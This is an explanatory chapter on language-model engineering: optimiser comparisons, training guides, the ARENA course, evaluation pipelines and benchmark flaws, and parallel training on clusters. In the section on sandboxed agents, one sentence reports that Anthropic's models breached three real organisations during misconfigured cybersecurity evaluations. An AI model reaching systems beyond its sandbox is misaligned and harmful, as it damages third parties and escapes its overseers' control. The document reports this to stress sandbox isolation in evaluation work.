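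### New optimisers against a tuned baseline

Keeping the settings fixed is harder to justify when testing an optimiser, because the best learning rate and weight decay differ between optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. Inventors of new optimisers had often claimed to train models twice as fast as AdamW. Many had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, but Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW itself about twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. An optimiser claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW might therefore be no better than AdamW with a corrected learning rate.

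To compare the optimisers fairly, they tuned each one in the same way. They tried every value on a list for one hyperparameter and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. Then they moved to the next hyperparameter, and repeated the cycle until no change lowered the loss by that much. In one example, doubling AdamW's warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

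This would have taken too much compute on large models, so they identified the settings whose best values changed with scale, tuned those on mid-sized models, and fitted a formula to predict the best values for a model with 1.2 billion weights. For AdamW, a full search at that size found settings that lowered the loss by less than 0.003 compared with the predicted ones.

Speed-up here means how many times more training data AdamW needs to reach the same loss as another optimiser. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and the other optimiser needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. The best speed-up for any optimiser was about 1.4, in the smallest models, and it fell to only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. In the longest runs at that size, Muon's average test score was 66.98 and AdamW's was 67.15, so Muon's lower loss did not lead to a higher test score.

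Several common shortcuts would have changed the optimisers' ranking. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both would have put one at a disadvantage. The ranking also changed as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so a comparison halfway through could identify the wrong optimiser as best.

The inventors of Sophia, another optimiser, had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their data loader did not fully shuffle the text. According to Wen and colleagues, this greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With full shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models under half a billion weights. A reader of the Sophia paper could hardly have found the problem, because it was in the data loader.

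Even careful re-tests can disagree. In a benchmark from about the same time, Semenov and colleagues found that two methods that average out gradient noise beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, because small batches favour methods that reduce noise. Semenov's team ran its most thorough tests with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. The teams probably chose different batch sizes because of their hardware. Semenov's team mostly used one to eight chips, and a larger cluster needs large batches to keep all its chips in use. If so, the best optimiser depends partly on how many chips a team has.

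Extending the results to commercial models is risky. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at seven billion weights, yet Moonshot AI trained the far larger Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. Nobody also trained K2 with AdamW, so its success does not refute the prediction. Wen and colleagues' runs used at most 16 times Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, whereas SmolLM3's training used more than 180 times. Muon performed best at low ratios, but Soap and Kron, two optimisers that also treat weight matrices as a whole, overtook it as the ratio rose.

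These re-tests suggest that knowledge of which component works best goes out of date faster than knowledge of how to compare components. The advice on comparison changed little. In 2021 Narang and colleagues recommended trying a change in several codebases and on varied tasks, keeping hyperparameters fixed where possible, and reporting the spread between runs. In 2026 Zhao and colleagues endorsed all of this and added that researchers should repeat the baseline with several seeds, judge changes to attention by test scores as well as loss, and check that training stays stable at a larger size.

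### Three guides compared

Comparing practical guides is another way to see which advice lasts. Three well-known ones span the change from mostly image networks to large language models. Karpathy (2019) wrote *A recipe for training neural networks* for people who could follow a tutorial but got poor results on their own problems. Google's guide followed in January 2023. Hugging Face published its playbook in October 2025 and has since revised it.

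| Advice | Karpathy, 2019 | Google Research, 2023 | Hugging Face, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a design that already works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add changes in small steps and test each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Begin with a well-established optimiser | Adam | The most popular one for the problem | AdamW |
| Study the data | The first step | Assumes this is done | The biggest influence on the result |
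| Check the evaluation code | Before training real models | Assumes a working pipeline | Reproduce published scores first |
| Prevent overfitting | A main stage of the work | One of several problems to look for | No chapter |
| Use plain gradient descent for image networks | Yes, if well tuned | A possible simple start | No |
| Tune nuisance settings separately for each version | No | Central | Partly |
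| Test mixtures of data sources | No | No | A main chapter |
| Replace failed machines, run RL post-training | No | No | Several chapters |

The advice in the first two rows is general engineering practice. Karpathy told readers to predict the effect of each addition and then check it, because many faults raise no error. He was writing mainly about image classifiers, but the SmolLM3 team worked in much the same way six years later.

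The advice that disappeared depended on a particular kind of model or amount of data. Karpathy thought well-tuned gradient descent would nearly always slightly beat Adam on convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time. That may still be true, but it doesn't help someone training a transformer on text. Overfitting is rarely a problem when pre-training a language model, but someone training on a few thousand medical scans still has to worry about it.

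Most of the new advice is about working at large scale, because few readers in 2019 had hundreds of chips to manage. Some of it came from new research. Google says the material on training failures in its guide could not have been written two years earlier, and warns that some of the guide's advice will inevitably need updating.

When a reader asked how long the Hugging Face playbook would stay up to date, one of its co-authors expected it to "remain relevant as long as the Transformers architecture does". The comparison suggests that different parts of the book will stay useful for different lengths of time. Its rules for ablations are older than the playbook and would still apply if another architecture replaced the transformer. Its list of recommended baseline models already needed revising in early 2026, and its comparison of four training frameworks could be out of date as soon as one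 of them changes.

Comparing the guides can mislead in several ways. A topic may be missing because the authors left it to others, as Google did with data cleaning. The guides also record only what somebody managed to put into words. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who write guides read one another, and advice can last because it works or because each author learned it from the previous one. *Tips & Tricks for Training Neural Networks*, a researcher's own list, opens by referring readers to Karpathy and telling them to "Do everything he says." *A Playbook for Tuning Deep Learning Models*, a set of university lecture notes, takes its tuning process from Google's guide. The re-tests of transformers and optimisers are better evidence for changing one thing at a time and measuring the noise, since they show what goes wrong otherwise.

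### How one course changed

A course has limited time and must leave material out, so its revisions show priorities that a guide of unlimited length does not. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. The table compares its second programme, in 2023, with its eighth, in May and June 2026.

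| Chapter | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5 days | 5 days, optional |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days | 5 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days |
| Training at Scale | Taught | Gone by January 2026 |
| Evaluating language models | No chapter | 5 days, in place by January 2026 |
| Alignment science | No chapter | Five units of online material, due in March 2026 |

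Interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, changed mainly in its details. *New ARENA material*, the announcement of the March revision, describes new units on reading information out of a model's internal values and on tracing how one part of a network affects another. It also describes splitting one long unit in two. Most of the older units stayed. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (August 2026) still listed exercises on a network that checks brackets and one that plays the board game Othello. Building a transformer from scratch was still the recommended preparation for all the new units.

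Training at Scale, the chapter closest to the subject of large training runs, disappeared from the course. This does not show that the skill became obsolete, because the course has moved towards studying the behaviour of finished models, and few people need to run a cluster for that work. *How ARENA course material gets made* also explains that an interpretability unit should cover an active area of research. That was one reason for leaving out causal tracing, an influential method that had become less active. Fundamentals and parts of reinforcement learning are exempt because later units build on them. The curriculum is therefore better evidence of what researchers are working on than of which skills are still useful.

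The advice on how to study changed too. Earlier versions told students to write the exercises without an AI coding assistant, so that they would understand details such as the matrix multiplications inside attention. The 2026 announcement leans towards letting more students use language models to go faster and pick out the exercises worth doing by hand. The details of attention are still correct, but the course now gives less priority to practising all of them.

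### Learning by training often

Hugging Face describes training language models as something people learn by doing, and doubts that reading is enough. It claims that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. It recommends a small, well-equipped team and a new model every two or three months.

After three years, the quarterly team would have trained 12 models and the yearly team three, a difference of two doublings of experience. Nobody has shown that the learning curve from early aircraft production applies here, but if it did, the quarterly team would need 36 per cent less labour per model than the yearly team. Frequent training also helps when knowledge expires quickly, because more of the team's experience comes from the current generation of models and people have less time between models to forget or leave.

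The evidence for the claim is thin. Hugging Face points to Qwen and DeepSeek, which have released strong models at a fast pace. But both also have a lot of compute and many skilled staff, and success makes it easier to pay for the next model. It's unclear from these examples how much practice helped and how much money did. Teams that trained often and failed are also less likely to be well known.

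Hugging Face also thinks that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. If so, frameworks and published baselines already contain much of the knowledge that once required a larger team. Those two or three people would hold the unwritten rest, so a team could lose a third or a half of it when one person leaves.

For someone who has only the text, small ablations are the most practical substitute for working on such a team. A learner can train a small model with too high a learning rate or badly shuffled data, and see what the curve looks like when she already knows the cause. She can also repeat a baseline with several seeds to see how often a gain disappears. Courses can provide this practice too. In one of the new ARENA exercises, students work out why an experiment failed.

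## Building evaluation pipelines

An evaluation pipeline gives a model a set of problems and scores its output. Engineers compare these scores at the end of every ablation, so a fault in the pipeline can waste as much work as a bug in the training code. They can't rely on scores from the training run instead. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a model that searched for facts before answering questions. Its training score held at about 0.50 while its accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

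### The parts of a pipeline

| Part | What it does | Typical fault | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Supply the problems and reference answers | A reference answer is wrong | Read the problems that strong models keep failing |
| Prompt format | Sets the wording and layout around each problem | It differs from the format behind a published score | Print the exact text that goes to the model |
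| Sampling settings | Control how the model picks tokens and how many it may write | The output stops before the answer | Count the outputs that reach the limit |
| Tools and scaffold | Let the model act, and manage its memory | The model loses track of earlier steps | Follow one attempt from start to finish |
| Answer extraction | Picks the final answer out of the output | It picks up the wrong text | Compare extracted answers with full outputs |
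| Scorer | Marks each answer | It rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | Run answers of known quality through it |
| Aggregation | Combines the marks into one score | It drops or misweights some items | Recompute the total from the separate marks |

Most of these checks involve reading transcripts, the full records of what a model received and wrote. In November 2023, a user of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, looked at how the model Mistral 7B had answered a reading test. The user reported in Hugging Face's discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) that the model had correctly answered the first question with "10", then continued with a passage about a basketball team. The pipeline had scored the whole text instead of just the number, so someone who saw only the low score would probably have concluded that the model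 read badly. Hugging Face's staff replied that they had found other problems in the scoring of that test too.

Sampling settings can also hide correct answers. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, sometimes at great length. Verma's first pipeline for a maths test cut the output off at 512 tokens and, if it found no properly marked answer, searched loosely for something that looked like one. The model seemed to be broken. Verma then turned thinking off, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and accepted only answers in the required format. The model scored 90.5 per cent, up from 89.5 per cent before training, a gain of two problems out of 200.

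In another test, a trained model with 14 billion weights beat the original model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable next token, but lost by 23.6 points with thinking mode on. Verma therefore insists on running both models through the same script, because a comparison with someone else's published score may only measure a difference in method. The engineer still has to choose the settings, preferably those the model's users will have.

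A scorer can be too strict even when it works as designed. Exact match accepts only the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Ouagadougou" and the model writes "Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso", precision is 1/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.25, while the exact-match score is 0.

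To find such cases, Verma's software saved each attempt's search queries, the documents it found and its final answer. The records showed that when the search agent failed on one set of questions, it had usually found the right evidence but worded its answer imprecisely. When it failed on questions about obscure people and things, it had usually not found the right document. Exact match scores both failures as zero, although fixing the first requires a better answer format and fixing the second requires a better search engine.

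Even combining subject scores into an overall score involves a choice. In *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), ykoreeda pointed out that the average of the subject scores in a multiple-choice test did not match the leaderboard's overall score. Hugging Face replied that it processed the results further after the harness had finished. If a model correctly answers 80 per cent of 100 history questions and 50 per cent of 400 law questions, the average of its two subject scores is 65 per cent, but it has answered 56 per cent of all the questions correctly.

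Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. If it makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the probability that a random choice of k attempts includes a success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20 per cent and pass@5 is 78 per cent. Verma found that training raised a model's pass@1 by about two points and lowered its pass@64 by about three. Either number would be accurate, so an engineer has to decide beforehand whether users will get one attempt or many.

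### How much of a score is luck

A test contains only some of the questions that somebody could have asked. If the questions are an independent random sample and the model's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

When a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent, the standard error of its score is 8.3 percentage points on a 36-question test and 2.2 points on a 500-question test. About 95 per cent of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which is 16 points either way for 36 questions and 4.4 for 500.

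Verma first compared checkpoints of the search agent on about 36 questions from each dataset. The best checkpoint got 66.7 per cent on one dataset and 41.7 per cent on another, but on 500 questions its scores dropped to 55.6 and 35.0 per cent. Some neighbouring checkpoints changed places in the ranking, although the best version of the agent stayed first.

A drop of 11 points on 36 questions is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. But choosing the checkpoint with the highest score makes it likely that luck raised that score. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and independent errors, the best will score about 63 per cent on average. The effect is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because they then share some of their luck.

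When two models answer different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √2 times that of a single model's score, or 3.2 points with 500 questions each. Verma thinks a 500-question test can reveal a five-point gap, which is too optimistic for separate samples but reasonable if both models answer the same questions. The engineer can then ignore every question on which they agree. If they disagree on 75 of the 500, the standard error of the gap is about √75/500, or 1.7 points.

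Very hard tests are often short, which makes this problem worse. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5 Pro had set a record of 13 per cent on 48 research-level problems from its FrontierMath mathematics test. GPT-5 Pro was one problem ahead of its nearest rival, and Epoch noted that this lead was not statistically significant.

Larger gaps on this test can also be due to chance. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the other 20. If the model had benefited from seeing the answers, it should have scored higher on the 28. Epoch did not consider the gap significant, and an exact test gives about a 7 per cent probability of a gap this large arising by chance.

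Using more questions reduces sampling error but doesn't fix a faulty pipeline. When Verma later retested the best search agent on 500 questions per dataset, its average fell from 30.8 per cent to 23.1. Sampling error can hardly explain a difference of nearly eight points. The cause may be the choice of questions, the description of the search tool, the answer extraction, the checkpoint or the search index. Verma won't quote a single average until the two results agree. A change in a software library made another result impossible to reproduce, so Verma now records the version of every component.

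The standard error above also leaves out luck in training. If repeated training runs have a standard deviation of σ, and the engineer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of runs needed for each version is about

15.7 × σ²/Δ²

Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each version, and detecting a 2-point gain takes nearly 100. Average test scores differed by only about 0.2 points between the pre-training runs that Zhao and colleagues repeated, so one run of each version would have clearly shown a 2-point gain. After applying the formula to earlier results, Verma withdrew a claim that storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 did not reduce quality, because the claim was based on one run.

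### Three ways to score the same test

Evaluation code sometimes affects the ranking more than the difference between models does. A well-known case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2023 people noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran the same questions.

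| Program | How it scores an answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code from Berkeley | The right letter must be the most probable of A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| Stanford's HELM | The model must write the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| EleutherAI's harness | The full text of the right answer must be the most probable | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

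LLaMA beat Falcon by seven or eight points under two of the programs and lost by four under the third. The prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether the word "Choices" came before the answers. But the Berkeley and Stanford programs gave nearly the same results even though their prompts differed, so the scoring method probably caused most of the gap.

Scoring the full text of each answer tends to favor shorter answers. Suppose the wrong answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and the right answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. The wrong answer is more probable, at 0.063 against 0.028, because it is shorter. If the program divides the logarithm of each answer's probability by its number of tokens, the right answer wins. A pipeline can use either method, and readers can't tell which one was used if a paper reports only an "MMLU score".

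No single method suits every purpose. GPT-NeoX scored near chance under the letter-based methods, so those scores would be little help in judging whether a change to such a model had improved it. Tests that work well for a finished model can also be useless for ablations. Hugging Face's training playbook recommends choosing ablation tests that can distinguish between setups early in training without too much noise.

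Volunteers updated EleutherAI's harness to match the original code, so later users got comparable results without needing to know the history. Other sources of confusion remained. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized companies for still reporting scores with non-standard prompts, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example.

### From multiple choice to agents in sandboxes

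Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers is fast and doesn't require extracting an answer from generated text. But companies that sell access to closed models don't always reveal these probabilities, and multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model can carry out a long task. Engineers therefore increasingly test models as agents. They place the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can edit files and run commands, then score what it has done.

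SWE-bench, from 2023, is an early example. It pairs reported bugs from 12 open-source Python projects with the changes that fixed them. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking tests that the old code passed. The model does not have access to either set of tests.

Such an evaluation needs a working copy of each project, with the right versions of its libraries. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems in a later version of the test, because it has validated only those on its own systems. Running the original human fix first is a useful check, since a failure then suggests a problem with the environment or the tests.

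The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, had to solve other problems when it tested models on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test of this kind. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its engineers found and fixed faults in the framework that ran the agents. They checked their setup by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. They also documented their hardware, because infrastructure can affect the results. For example, a program that runs out of memory may look like a failed solution.

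A test of an agent also measures its tools. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compared many systems, and ChatGPT Agent, the only one with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Anyone who attributed those results to mathematical ability alone would have overrated it.

Engineers also have to make sure an agent can't reach anything outside the sandbox. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

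### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

Scaffolds now cause even larger differences than the MMLU programs did. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which puzzled its developers because the model had beaten longer games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they examined its attempts and saw that it thought for a long time before each move but made little progress. The harness was deleting the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also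 dropped the oldest messages.

The developers kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the test's organisers also found a large effect. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next flagship model under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows some of the results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

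| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort than in the Standard harness at the highest effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. OpenAI argues that people should test models with the settings they will use in practice, which is good advice for a company choosing a model for real work. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, although it may still favour those whose training happened to involve keeping written notes. ARC Prize now reports results from both approaches.

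According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same mistake. Under the Standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

### How quickly tests expire

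A test can stop being useful because models have seen the answers, its remaining problems are faulty, or the best models solve nearly everything. The first two affected SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 per cent and was rising slowly.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious flaws. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed unless the model happened to choose that name. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the description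 left out.

About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 per cent. Some models passed flawed problems anyway, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them referred to a later version of the software that included a parameter the tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

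OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation about five months later. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI checked the tasks in much the same way. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of them are broken. If a broken task always made a good solution fail, no model could have scored much above 70 per cent. Some faults must therefore have let models pass, or the models must have guessed or remembered what the tests required. OpenAI did find tests that accepted incomplete work, so a scorer needs checking for undeserved passes as well as unfair failures.

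The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 per cent, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 98 per cent in *GPT-6 Astra*. QbitAI reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

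Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 items, one of them in its own grader. Because Epoch had kept the models' solutions, it could regrade them without new runs. A larger review followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The 38 and 98 per cent scores therefore come from different versions of the test, and a model may have lost marks for correct answers on the old version.

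| Test | Start | Change in its usefulness | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Released August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 | 5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Released July 2025 | Saturated in September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Released March 2026 | 99.9% under one harness in September 2026 | 6 months |

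All four tests attracted attention for how fast models improved on them, so their lifetimes are not typical. Models still have room to improve on ARC-AGI-3 under its Standard harness. A test that no longer separates the best models can remain useful for smaller ones if its scorer works and its answers have not leaked.

### Which evaluation skills last

Reading transcripts is part of general craft and has remained useful through the change from text completion to agents. The leaderboard user in 2023 and OpenAI's developers in 2026 worked with very different models, but each found the fault by looking at what the model had produced. Calculating a standard error is also general craft, because the same formula applies to any test that marks independent answers right or wrong.

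Knowledge of prompt formats is tied to particular models and scoring methods. In 2023 it was useful to know that a model might not answer a multiple-choice question with one of the four letters unless the prompt contained worked examples. This matters little when evaluating an agent that edits code in a sandbox. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard that made these details important, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

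Scaffolds change even when the test stays the same. Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the same month OpenAI gave up on the test. An engineer who had learned to work around the old scaffold's weaknesses would have had to start again. But engineers can still ask of any scaffold what the model can see at each step and what it has lost, which are the questions that exposed the ARC-AGI-3 fault.

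Knowledge of a particular benchmark loses its value when people stop using that benchmark. A list of the broken problems in SWE-bench Verified is now of little use, but someone who had learned from them to recognise overly strict tests could have spotted the same fault in SWE-bench Pro.

Software can already do part of this checking. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI first used an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, identified 249. The two groups differed most on tests that let incomplete work through. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents and researcher did so in 4.1 per cent.

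Another approach is to choose problems that are easier to score. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asks models to settle 68 open mathematical conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model gets $300 per problem, and Astra settled two of the 68 (3 per cent). This kind of scoring doesn't rely on reference answers, which could be wrong, or on extracting answers from ordinary text. Somebody still has to check that each Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture, because the computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

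## Running training on large clusters

A model with 70 billion weights does not fit on one chip during training. Most teams train with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision, doing most arithmetic in 16 bits and keeping some values in 32. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free guide to training on many chips, gives the memory this requires per weight.

| Stored value | Bytes per weight |
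|---|---|
| Weight in 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient in 16 bits | 2 |
| Copy of the weight in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages, in 32 bits | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes per weight, training a model with seventy billion weights takes 1,120 GB, enough to fill fourteen 80 GB H100s before storing any activations. Frameworks that add up gradients in 32 bits need 1,400 GB. Training entirely in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes per weight, so mixed precision doesn't reduce the 1,120 GB total, but it does make the arithmetic faster and shrink the activations.

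Activations are the intermediate results that a chip keeps until it has computed the gradients. For a standard transformer in mixed precision they take about

L × s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h) bytes

where L is the number of layers, s the sequence length, b the number of sequences, h the width and a the number of attention heads. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 heads, so one sequence of 4,096 tokens needs 521 GB. The attention scores, one for every pair of tokens in every head, account for 430 GB of this. Most frameworks now recompute the scores when they need them, which leaves 91 GB. Recomputing nearly everything saves far more memory but adds about 30 per cent to the arithmetic.

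Time is the other limit. SmolLM3's weights, gradients and optimiser state take only 48 GB, but its main run used 276,480 chip-hours, which is over 31 years on a single chip.

This way of counting works for any network, but the 16-byte total is specific to Adam and these number formats. Muon keeps one running average instead of two, so the weights it handles need 12 bytes each.

### Four ways to divide the work

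Engineers usually combine several methods of spreading a model over many chips.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and its own share of the batch | Gradients, once per step | The model is too big, or the batch has too few sequences |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results, inside every layer | The links between chips are slow |
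| Pipeline parallelism | A group of layers | Activations, where one group ends and the next begins | The batch has too few pieces to keep every chip busy |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens, on their way to and from the experts | Too many tokens go to the same experts or to distant machines |

Data parallelism needs the fewest changes to the model's code. If a batch of about four million tokens contains 1,024 sequences and each chip can process two at a time, then with 128 chips, each processes four pairs before the weights change, and with 512 chips, each processes one pair. Any chips beyond 1,024 would have no sequences to process. Chips can exchange some gradients while calculating others, but Hugging Face found that network delays become noticeable at about 512 chips.

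A variant called fully sharded data parallelism stores only part of the model on each chip and fetches the rest layer by layer. With 64 chips, each stores 17.5 GB of the 1,120 GB, but the chips exchange about 50 per cent more data per step.

Tensor parallelism relies on a property of matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A and then by a matrix B (real layers apply a simple function in between, which changes nothing here). One chip takes the left half of A's columns and the top half of B's rows, and the other chip takes the rest:

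XAB = XA₁B₁ + XA₂B₂

In tensor parallelism, each chip computes one term of a sum, and the chips exchange results only to add them up. The next layer can't start until the sum arrives, so this exchange is hard to overlap with computation. When Hugging Face went from 8 chips in one machine to 16 in two, throughput per chip typically fell by about 43 per cent. In a similar test of pipeline parallelism, it fell by only 14 per cent.

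A pipeline leaves some groups of layers idle for part of the time. The last group, for example, cannot start until the first piece of the batch reaches it. With p groups and m pieces, this idle time adds a fraction (p − 1)/m to the ideal time. With eight groups, a batch split into eight pieces takes 88 per cent longer than the ideal, and one split into 32 pieces takes 22 per cent longer. Newer schedules, such as the one DeepSeek used for its V3 model, fill most of the idle time by postponing the part of the gradient calculation that no other layer needs, but they are much harder to program.

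Expert parallelism doesn't divide the layers that all tokens share, so teams combine it with data parallelism. DeepSeek-V3's router sends each token to experts on at most four machines to limit network traffic, so the network determined part of the model's design.

To choose a combination, an engineer compares the time for arithmetic with the time for moving data. For the 70-billion-weight model again, with four million tokens per step and 1,024 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the arithmetic takes about four seconds. Sharding the model across all the chips requires each chip to exchange about 420 GB per step, which takes over eight seconds on a network that carries 50 GB a second to each chip. If each machine first splits every matrix over its eight chips, the traffic between machines drops to an eighth and takes about one second, so it can run during the arithmetic without lengthening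 the step.

Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of course slides, teaches a similar order of preference, starting with data parallelism, then adding tensor parallelism within a machine, and then adding a pipeline. The usual limit of eight chips for tensor parallelism is tied knowledge, because it comes from machines with eight chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips with fast links, which makes that limit outdated. An engineer who remembers to keep the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links can work out the new one.

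### When machines fail

All the chips in a run normally have to finish each step together, so one failure can stop thousands of them. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours.

That is one interruption for every 51,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes. This estimate assumes that failures are independent and that interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, but a larger network may also introduce additional faults.

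Reliability per chip can improve a great deal. OPT-175B's training run, with nearly all its restarts in late 2021, restarted about once per 14,000 chip-hours, nearly four times the Llama 3 rate. Newer accounts are less exact. Hugging Face mentions only occasional restarts from failed machines during SmolLM3's month on 384 chips. At Llama 3's rate, there would have been five or six, which is consistent with that description, but without a count there is no way to tell whether the rate has changed since 2024.

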